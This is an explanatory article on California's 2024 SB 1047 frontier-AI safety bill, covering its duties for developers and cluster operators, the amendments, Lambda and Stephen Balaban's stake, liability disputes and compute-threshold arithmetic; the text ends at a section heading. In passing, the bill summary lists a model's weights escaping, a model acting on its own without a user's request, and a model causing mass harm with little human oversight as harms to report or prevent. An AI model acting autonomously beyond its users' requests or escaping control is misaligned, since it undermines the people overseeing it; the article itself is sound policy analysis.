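# Stephen Balaban and the case against California's SB 1047

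## What SB 1047 would have required

Stephen Balaban co-founded Lambda, a San Francisco company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run AI models. He was its chief executive during the fight over SB 1047 and remained so until May 2026, when he became head of technology, according to Bloomberg's *AI Cloud Provider Lambda Taps Former Sprint CEO as New Leader* (2026). Lambda had reason to read the bill closely because it would have put duties on anyone operating a large enough cluster of machines and heavier duties on the developers who might rent them.

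SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of these models to plan for a short list of catastrophes and test whether their models could cause them. The state's attorney general would have enforced these requirements.

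Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it from outside the legislature: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. They wanted to stop future models from helping someone build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. With Congress doing nothing, they and Wiener wanted California to require precautions that some developers already took voluntarily. Both aims appear in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release from the senator's office announcing the bill. In the same release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California raised a separate concern about a few corporations controlling the market. The bill addressed this with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster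 for researchers and startups. The release also carried an endorsement from Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, so at least one other seller of GPU time initially supported the bill.

### Which models and which harms

The August version of the bill, which reached the governor, defined a "covered model" as one whose training took both more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), and more than $100 million worth of computing at average cloud prices. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of these steps.

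To count as a computing cluster under the bill, an installation had to have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical peak and would take longer. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office described a model trained with 10^26 operations as substantially more powerful than anything then in existence.

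Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data to change its behaviour or add skills, could also create a covered model. Under the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the two FLOP figures but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

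SB 1047's definition of a covered model made no distinction between open-weight and closed models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model, often called "open source" in the debate over the bill, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers.

The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for copies and modified versions of covered models. In the final wording, this included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy counted if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars. The exclusion was probably a drafting error, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language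 guide sympathetic to the bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. Developers would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because their safety plans had to deal with modification after training by any means.

"Critical harm" was the term for what all this should prevent. It covered four kinds of event:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, causing mass casualties;
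- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, where the model either carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where a person who did the same would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

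The last item was open-ended, but the exclusions narrowed which harms counted. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the developer's work on the model did not cause or materially enable it. The list did not include bias, misinformation or job losses, which took up much of the wider argument about AI in 2024.

### A developer's duties

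The bill defined the developer as whoever trained the model. A cloud company renting machines to that developer would have had a separate, shorter set of duties, mainly to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model and to be able to cut off their access.

Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the company would avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure, including how the tests allowed for later modification of the model, and the conditions under which the company would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. A senior employee had to take responsibility for compliance. The company had to review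 the protocol every year and publish it, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and the attorney general could ask for the full text.

The bill would have held developers to a standard of reasonable care, meaning the caution a sensible developer would take in the circumstances. It did not prescribe particular tests or security measures.

Before releasing a covered model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. These rules also covered any other use of the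 model beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company would have had to do the assessment before using a new model internally.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to halt training promptly and to shut down the model and every derivative under its control. When deciding whether to use this ability, the developer would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the final text covered only copies under the developer's control, it did not require developers of open-weight models to shut down copies on other people's machines, which they cannot do.

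From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance and send it to the attorney general. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release.

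The developer would have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good grounds to believe it had happened. Safety incidents included theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Each would have counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

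**Whistleblowers.** Under SB 1047, developers and their contractors would not have been allowed to stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for doing so. The bill would also have protected contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Employees could have reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm even if it was too small to be covered by the bill and the company had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send whoever reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation.

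*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, judged the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. That is a fair point about the assessments, but it applies less to the rules that would have bound companies to a yearly outside audit and the 72-hour deadline.

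### From the May version to the August version

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It passed three Senate committees without a vote against, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Opposition grew in the Assembly. Its Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9–1 on 2 July and its Appropriations Committee 11–3 on 15 August, the day the sponsors set out a long list of amendments. New text followed on 19 and 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. These dates and votes come from the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported an early Assembly count of 41–9.

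The May version, unlike the one described above, based a developer's duties on whether its model might have a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to cause one of the listed catastrophes far more easily than without it. Before training, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by showing that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability, with a margin for safety and for later modification. Since the model did not exist yet, the developer had to compare it with existing ones. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explained that the developer would argue that its model was going to be weaker than an existing one that either already had an exemption or was not covered and plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The exemption removed most of the duties, but the developer had to certify its claim under penalty of perjury.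 A developer who got it wrong in good faith could correct the mistake by reporting it within 30 days of the end of training and ceasing to operate the model until it complied.

The certificates would have gone to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would also have issued safety guidance, charged fees and advised the attorney general on violations.

| | May version | August version | When it changed |
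|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 FLOP, or enough computing to expect the performance of a 2024 model of that size | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million; or a covered model plus fine-tuning of at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | $100 million test on 5 June; fine-tuning figure later in June; $10 million floor in August |
| Certification | To the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the attorney general, with no perjury clause | August |
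| Legal standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to win an exemption; otherwise a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care | Exemption reworded on 5 June and dropped later that month; reasonable care in August |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division, a new office in the Department of Technology | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve its regulations | Five-member board placed over the Division in June; Division abolished in August |
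| When the state could sue | On reasonable cause to believe that someone was in violation; penalties did not depend on harm, but damages and court orders required harm or an imminent threat | For any violation, but with most penalties on developers limited to harm or an imminent threat | August |

The first row mattered a good deal to smaller companies. Under the May wording, a cheap model could in time become a covered one, because training methods improve and a later model may match the 2024 standard with far less computing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as printed on 5 June, removed that possibility and added the $100 million test. That print also changed the rules on fine-tuning. In May, a modified copy remained a derivative of the original model however much further training it received. From June, enough fine-tuning made it a new model, and the person who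 had fine-tuned it became its developer.

The perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division lasted longer. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, attacked both early. On 5 April its news service, CalChamber (2024), criticised the Division's purview as "ambiguous and ambitious" and the penalties as excessive, citing the risk of criminal liability and of court orders to delete a model. This was an accurate account of the bill, and it was still accurate in July, when Orrick (2024), a law firm, was telling clients that developers would have to certify compliance to the Division under penalty of perjury. The Division, the perjury clause and the explicit mention of deletion stayed in the bill until the August amendments removed them, so objections to them no longer applied in September.

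Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, writing for the sponsors, said developers would now have to publish their protocols and audit reports, which earlier drafts had them send only to the Division. Audits would also begin earlier than 2028, the start date in the June version.

Calvin presented the change to the enforcement rules as an answer to fears of premature lawsuits, and for monetary penalties it largely was. But the final text let the attorney general seek an injunction over any violation, whether or not it had caused or threatened harm. Calvin replied that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That limit comes from general law rather than the bill, and a judge would decide how it applied.

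## Balaban's public record and Lambda's stake in the bill

Balaban reportedly opposed SB 1047 in posts on X from the account stephenbalaban. The text of those posts is not available and no known press report quotes them, so it is unclear what he objected to or which version of the bill he meant.

Balaban's name does not appear on *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom to veto the bill. A copy from September 2024 lists 228 signatures, including a few duplicates, and no signatory gave Lambda as an employer. This is weak evidence, since the list was still growing. Employees of Nvidia, which makes the chips Lambda rents out, did sign. So did Eric Auld of Together AI, which also sells GPU time, and he called the bill "quite premature". More than 140 technology companies signed a separate letter from the startup investor Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over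 California AI legislation*. It is unclear whether Lambda was one of them.

Balaban gave his general view of AI two years later, in an interview dated 2 July 2026, Investment Reports' *Stephen Balaban* (2026). The interview does not discuss SB 1047 or any other AI regulation. Asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity, Balaban said that every technology, such as nuclear power, social media or petrochemicals, has powerful good and bad effects, and that people have to deal with the bad ones. He thought the overall record was strongly positive, since poor Americans now have refrigeration and lighting that royalty in the 1500s lacked.

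The interviewer asked whether AI was different in kind from earlier inventions. Balaban said it continued the technological revolutions that began with the computer in 1950. He described the argument that AI will let capital replace labour entirely, but said a great deal of evidence contradicts the claim that "this time is different", citing economic growth and energy use. He said people had raised the same fears about the loom and the cotton gin. He attributed the recurring worry to fear of uncertainty, saying people tend to prefer a small known harm to an outcome they cannot predict.

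Most of this concerns jobs and living standards. SB 1047 dealt with rare catastrophes, and a long history of economic growth is little evidence of whether a future model could help someone make a biological weapon. People may worry because they fear uncertainty, but they could still be right. Someone could agree with everything Balaban said in the interview and still have supported the bill, so the interview is no substitute for the missing posts.

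### What Lambda sold in 2024

Stephen and Michael Balaban founded Lambda in 2012. Stephen Balaban told Investment Reports that the company began as a face-recognition service, took on consulting work to stay in business, and in 2015 had a product called DreamScope that turned photographs into paintings. It later began supplying computing power.

By 2024 Lambda was renting out GPUs over the internet and selling hardware for customers to run on their own premises. That February, the research firm Sacra described Lambda as a developer-friendly alternative to CoreWeave, a larger GPU cloud, and put Lambda's revenue at about $250 million a year, according to *No side quests for Lambda* (Asplund, 2026). Lessie AI's undated profile, *Stephen Balaban*, includes Balaban's sales pitch from around this period, which advertised Lambda as the world's least expensive GPU cloud and offered H100s, then Nvidia's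 main chip for training AI, at $1.89 an hour.

Lambda later took on much larger customers, including Microsoft and Nvidia. TBPN Digest's *Lambda Labs CEO Stephen Balaban on raising $1.5B equity round* (2025) reported that the company also gave up its hardware business, which was worth $200 million. Lambda's stake in SB 1047 was in its cloud business. The bill would hardly have affected the hardware business because it placed its duties on whoever operated a cluster, so a customer who bought and ran Lambda's servers would have been responsible for them.

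### The rules for computing clusters

The final text of SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, could train AI, and were connected by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Two machines could be connected indirectly, through fast links to a third, and the machines did not have to be in one building or in California. A spring 2024 analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee contains the same definition, so lawmakers left it unchanged while they rewrote the rules for developers.

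Most customers of a large cluster would have noticed no change, because the operator's duties began only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. For a new model, that meant passing the 10^26 FLOP and $100 million thresholds. The bill did not settle whether the lower thresholds for fine-tuning also counted, so a cautious operator might have applied the rules to customers spending just over $10 million. It also did not define the period over which an operator should add up a customer's use.

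For customers above the line, the bill set a know-your-customer rule, a duty to identify customers and keep records of the kind that banks already have. The operator needed written policies to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, email address and telephone number, along with payment details such as card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
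- check the customer's information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer reached the machines, with the date and time of every access or administrative action;
- keep records of its own compliance for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or operate models.

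The April print of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) had a broader assessment, in which operators had to ask whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, even if the customer only wanted to run a finished model for its users. The final text says "train" instead, although the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* still says "deploy."

The operator only had to know whether a customer intended to train a covered model and have records showing that it had asked. If the customer did, the operator did not have to refuse the business, notify the state or check that the customer had a safety plan.

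It is less certain how much of this the attorney general could see. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says an operator would not have had to hand over the customer records themselves. The bill's phrase "appropriate records of actions taken" could support that reading but does not expressly exclude customer data. The bill would have let operators limit the personal information they held, for example by accepting a company's contact details in place of a named employee's.

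The shutdown rule went furthest. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarised it as the ability to shut down machines training an advanced AI model. The final text also covered machines running a model, and it was not limited to covered models. But it required only that operators be able to shut a customer down, and did not say when they should do so. The bill required developers, but not cloud companies, to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Cloud companies can normally cut off customers who stop paying, so they probably already had the ability the rule required.

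An operator that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Unlike most penalties on developers, these would not have required the attorney general to show that the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an order or for damages. The maximum for a first violation was small for a company with Lambda's 2024 revenue, but the $10 million cap was about 4% of that revenue.

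The bill that Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in February also required cloud companies to set transparent prices and not discriminate between customers. That would have affected a company like Lambda every day, whether or not any customer came near the threshold. The final bill contains no rule on pricing.

### Whether Lambda's clusters would have counted

Lambda would have exceeded the bill's networking threshold. The sales line in Lessie AI's profile advertises connections of 3,200 gigabits per second, 32 times that threshold.

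Capacity was a much harder test to meet. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common choice for training in 2024, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them. But the bill did not specify a precision. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would have been enough. Nvidia's highest advertised speed is double that again, but it is based on calculations in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. At that speed, about 25,000 chips would have been enough.

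No figure for Lambda's largest cluster in 2024 is public, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. At $1.89 an hour, $250 million pays for about 15,000 H100s running all year, and the true number was probably lower because some of the revenue came from hardware. Asplund puts annualised revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025, up 79% in a year, which implies about $425 million at the end of 2024. That would pay for nearly 26,000 H100s if Lambda had sold nothing else. Even then, all of them would have had to be in one cluster to reach the lowest of the possible thresholds. The estimate could be well off because it relies on one advertised price and leaves out idle machines. Still, Lambda's clusters probably did not meet the definition when the bill reached Newsom.

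This also leaves a gap in the bill. A cluster of 20,000 H100s falls below 10^20 operations per second on any of these readings. Those chips would complete 10^26 operations in just under five months at 40% of their 16-bit peak, a realistic rate for a large training run. The job would cost about $130 million at Lambda's advertised price. The company renting out the machines would have no duties under the bill, even though its customer would have trained a covered model and taken on all the duties of a developer.

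Lambda's direct interest in 2024 therefore lay mainly in its plans to grow, because larger clusters would have made it a regulated operator. It also had an indirect interest through its customers, as any rule that changed how much developers trained, or where, would have affected demand for GPUs. A customer large enough to trigger the duties would have been exceptional for Lambda at the time, since $100 million was two-fifths of its annual revenue.

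CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster, gave Lambda another reason to pay attention, since it was meant for researchers and startups, who were also among Lambda's customers. But the final bill only created a group to design the cluster, and only if the legislature funded it in a later budget.

These interests do not show what Lambda or Balaban thought of the bill, since the founder of another GPU seller, the San Francisco Compute Company, endorsed it.

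### Lambda since the veto

Lambda has since grown well past the bill's threshold. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda* that Lambda's customers can now assemble clusters of up to 165,000 Nvidia GPUs. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, such a cluster could perform 1.65 × 10^20 operations per second.

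On 5 May, Lambda (2026) announced Balaban's new job as chief technology officer, which covers technology strategy and product vision. Michel Combes, a former head of the telephone company Sprint, took over as chief executive. The company aims to manage three gigawatts of AI computing by 2030.

Lambda's largest reported contract is with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and asked for changes to SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic agreed to spend $35 billion on computing from Lambda, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (1 September 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal and Reuters, and neither company had announced the deal. The machines will go into a data centre of about 350 megawatts in Nueces County, Texas, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bets $35 Bn on AI Computing With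 Nvidia-Backed Lambda*.

In the July interview, Balaban estimated that a GPU draws roughly a kilowatt. At that rate, the site could power about 350,000 of them. A single cluster of that size, running at H100 speed, would exceed three times the bill's threshold. If SB 1047 had become law in its final form, Lambda would probably have had to apply the know-your-customer rule to Anthropic. Lambda would have needed little extra work to identify a customer that has signed a $35 billion contract. Logging every administrative action on hundreds of thousands of chips would have taken more work, though cloud companies already keep many such logs for security and billing.

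## Developer liability and the compute thresholds

Many critics of SB 1047 complained that it would make developers answer for other people's crimes. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, pressed this complaint hard. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a16z partner Midha (2024) compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. Midha wanted no liability for building a model and more enforcement against people who misuse one.

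*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, repeated an example from Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. A hacker with poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email from the IT director of a wastewater plant, then uses the email to steal passwords. The hacker wrote all the malicious code, but Ball thought the chatbot's developer might face an investigation for perjury.

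### What had to happen before a developer paid

Under the August version, only the attorney general could have sued, and to win a penalty over a harm like this one the state would have had to show that:

1. the company had trained a covered model, which required more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing, or had fine-tuned one on a large scale;
2. the company had broken one of its own duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm;
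3. this violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

A user's crime would not by itself have put the developer in violation. The developer's duty of care concerned critical harms, so an attack on the wastewater plant in Ball's example would normally have mattered only if it threatened mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The model would also have had to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it, and writing a good email for the attacker would not have met that requirement.

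The third condition was looser than the bill's author made it sound. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs." But civil penalties did not depend on harm until August, and even then a single injury could satisfy the condition. A suit over a minor injury seems unlikely, since the state would still have had to trace the injury to a breach of the bill's safety rules.

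The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. The cost was calculated at average cloud rates. For a model that took $140 million of computing power, the maximum would be $14 million for the first violation and $42 million for any later one. The May version had based the percentages on all development costs except labour, but the California Legislature narrowed this to computing power in June.

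In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) called these penalties "massive", but they were small compared with the harms in question. For a model that only just qualified, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million damage threshold. Damages could have cost developers more, because the attorney general could have sought them without any cap, along with punitive damages, which California courts award for malice, oppression or fraud. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

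Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a developer of any size could already sue under ordinary negligence law. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis cited this rule as existing law. a16z answered that this liability is limited in practice, because software usually comes with a contract and courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. That is a reasonable point about business customers, but it has little bearing on people injured by a biological weapon, who would have no contract with the developer.

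Still, Wiener's comparison left out that SB 1047's penalties would have come on top of private lawsuits, because the bill expressly preserved existing law. It also left out that the bill would have let the state act before anyone was hurt, whereas an ordinary claim for damages requires harm.

a16z further argued that the bill was unnecessary because building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. Those laws punish the attacker, but they do not make anyone test a model before releasing it. The developer is the only party able to do that, and this is the best reason for giving it some of the responsibility. Midha's carmaker comparison is weaker for the same reason, since carmakers do have to test their cars and can be liable for unsafe designs.

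### The perjury dispute

Until August, the bill required a senior officer to certify the developer's compliance under penalty of perjury. The startup investor Y Combinator said developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Chamber of Progress noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

Wiener called the jail claim false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie, not a mistaken prediction. a16z largely conceded this, although it described the legal test as willfulness rather than intent. Its better argument was that the certificate required an officer to swear to the size of the harms a model might cause and the chance that the company's precautions would fail, when nobody can know either with much confidence. a16z expected lawyers to advise listing every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less useful to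 the state.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that no criminal penalties remained after the August version dropped the clause. Officers would still have had to sign a statement containing the same kinds of risk assessment, so they would still have had some incentive to list everything, though a weaker one. Lawmakers dealt with honest errors more directly in SB 53, Wiener's successor bill. According to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to that bill exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

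### What a court would have called reasonable care

Midha said in June that developers would have to prove nobody could possibly use their models for the listed harms. This was already wrong, because the 5 June text asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. a16z fairly objected that the bill gave no other indication of what the phrase meant. The August version replaced it with reasonable care, a standard that courts have applied to other products and professions for generations, though they had very little experience of applying it to AI models.

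The California Legislature's final text listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive, so a company could have followed its own protocol and still lost in court. The comparison with other companies would have been unusual because so few could afford to train a covered model. One cautious developer might have raised the standard for all of them, but if they were all careless, each would have had a partial defence.

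The bill's timing made liability harder to predict. Penalties would have applied to violations from 1 January 2026, but the state's guidance on preventing unreasonable risks was not due until a year later. The rules for auditors were due at the same time, even though audits would have begun in 2026. In the meantime, companies would have had to rely on federal guidance and industry practice.

A court would also have had to decide when a model had "materially enabled" a harm, because the bill did not define the phrase. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. If two companies had released equally capable models, each could have argued that the attacker would otherwise have used the other's. The bill's exception for publicly available information did not settle this, because it applied only to information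 available from sources other than covered models.

### What 10^26 operations cost

The other main objection was to the thresholds. Midha likened training compute to the steel in a car, which roughly indicates the car's size but not what it can do. Midha also predicted that better training methods and cheaper computing would soon bring small companies under the bill.

Neither trend would have had that effect by itself under the August version, which covered a new model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. Better methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so the model is less likely to pass 10^26. Cheaper computing lets smaller companies afford 10^26 operations, but it also lowers the cost of the run towards $100 million.

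The calculation is simple. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The number of chip-hours needed is therefore:

10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million

The run costs about $140 million at $2 an hour and $133 million at the $1.89 Lambda advertised. A drop of only a quarter from Lambda's price, to about $1.42, would have brought the cost to $100 million. Below that price, a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP would no longer have been covered. The law firm Foley & Lardner's July briefing, *California Dreamin'* (2024), already put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at approximately $100 million.

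For comparison, Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP over 30.84 million H100-hours, or about 35% of the chip's peak 16-bit throughput.

| Training run | H100-hours | Cost at $1.89 an hour | Covered by the August version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) | 31 million | $58 million | No, below both thresholds |
| Just over 10^26 FLOP at 40% of 16-bit peak | 70 million | $133 million | Yes |
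| Just over 10^26 FLOP at Llama's efficiency | 81 million | $153 million | Yes |
| Just over 10^26 FLOP at 40% of 8-bit peak | 35 million | $66 million | No, too cheap |

The last row optimistically assumes that the developer gets the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic, but it shows that a company could have dropped below the cost threshold through better engineering, with no change in rental prices.

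These figures also make a16z's claims about startups hard to accept. The firm said that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, and pointed to startups that had raised more than that. But one of the world's largest technology companies used only about $58 million of computing, at Lambda's price, to train its biggest model. Startups also have to spend the money they raise on staff, data and experiments, and it isn't clear that any of these counted towards the threshold.

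Midha asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data, human feedback and earlier training runs. Under the bill, it included only the cost of computing power, as the developer reasonably assessed it using average market prices when training began. The bill did not specify whether to include failed runs and preliminary experiments, which can add a good deal to the total.

a16z also misapplied the fine-tuning threshold. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, including Llama 3.1 405B, and expected the number covered by the bill to triple within a year. That threshold applied only to further training of a model that was already covered. None of the three was made that way, and there were no covered models yet to fine-tune.

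### Who could change the numbers

a16z warned that regulators would have too much freedom to extend the bill to startups. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have had to review both FLOP figures every year, with its new board approving any change. It had to consider the compute used by models already found to be dangerous, similar federal thresholds, and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers.

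The agency could change the FLOP figures but not the dollar figures. It could have excluded more models by raising the FLOP figures, but it could not have covered a model that cost less than the dollar minimum. Even if it had lowered the main threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the figure used in the European Union's AI Act, Llama 3.1 405B would still have been left out at Lambda's price. The dollar minimum protected small companies, but it would also have prevented the agency from covering cheap models that turned out to be dangerous.

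The May version had no such protection, because it also covered models expected to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had used that much compute, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that might not exist.

The May wording could also have covered very cheap models. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks after about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of Meta's total. At $2 an hour, that is under $6 million. V3 might not have matched a 10^26 FLOP model, but after a few more improvements of that size, the May wording would have covered models costing a few million dollars. Midha's prediction was a good criticism of that version, but the wording had been removed two weeks before a16z published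 the interview.

### Which models have passed 10^26 FLOP

a16z was right that the largest models would soon pass the compute threshold. It cited growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year, and at that rate a developer starting from Llama 3.1 405B would need about eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 seven months after Llama. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3 had used more than four times the threshold, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had used about five times. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably passed it as well.

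Epoch AI's estimates put two models, and probably three, above the compute threshold by mid-2025. The number has almost certainly grown since, but no reliable count exists for 2026 because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

None of these developers was small. xAI was a startup less than two years old when it released Grok 3, but it had raised billions of dollars. a16z had called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. The evidence so far suggests they would have covered only a few very well-funded companies, and the $100 million minimum would have kept newly trained models from smaller companies outside the bill. A developer could also be covered for fine-tuning an existing covered model, but only if the computing cost more than $10 million.

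### Small models can be dangerous too

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported the opposite worry among some supporters of regulation, who thought that limiting the bill to the largest and best-financed models weakened it. Newsom later made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill.

In a June 2024 analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, but that a future model trained with only 10^25 FLOP might, as data and model design improved. They also said the 10^26 threshold might prove too low, and that testing models trained with that much compute could be pointless once far larger ones existed.

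They used fine-tuning as an example. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The bill's fine-tuning threshold, however, was nearly a third of the compute needed for a new covered model. A company could therefore change a model's behaviour substantially with far less compute than the threshold.

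The compute threshold also leaves out smaller specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same 10^26 figure for general models but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 adopted only the higher figure, although biological weapons were among the main harms it was meant to prevent.

The case for using compute anyway is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when many of the bill's duties would have begun but the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. Wiener defended the threshold as a way to spare models that testing had already shown to lack the most dangerous abilities. Used this way, compute determines only which developers have to investigate, and whether a model is considered dangerous depends on the test results. That answers Midha's point about steel, but the threshold would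 still miss a dangerous model that costs $5 million to train.

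## Open-source developers, startups, California's competitiveness and the veto

Few startups would have trained a covered model, but many build their products on models that larger companies give away. Critics of SB 1047 thought the bill would hurt these startups by frightening the larger companies into keeping their models private.

### Why a company might stop releasing weights

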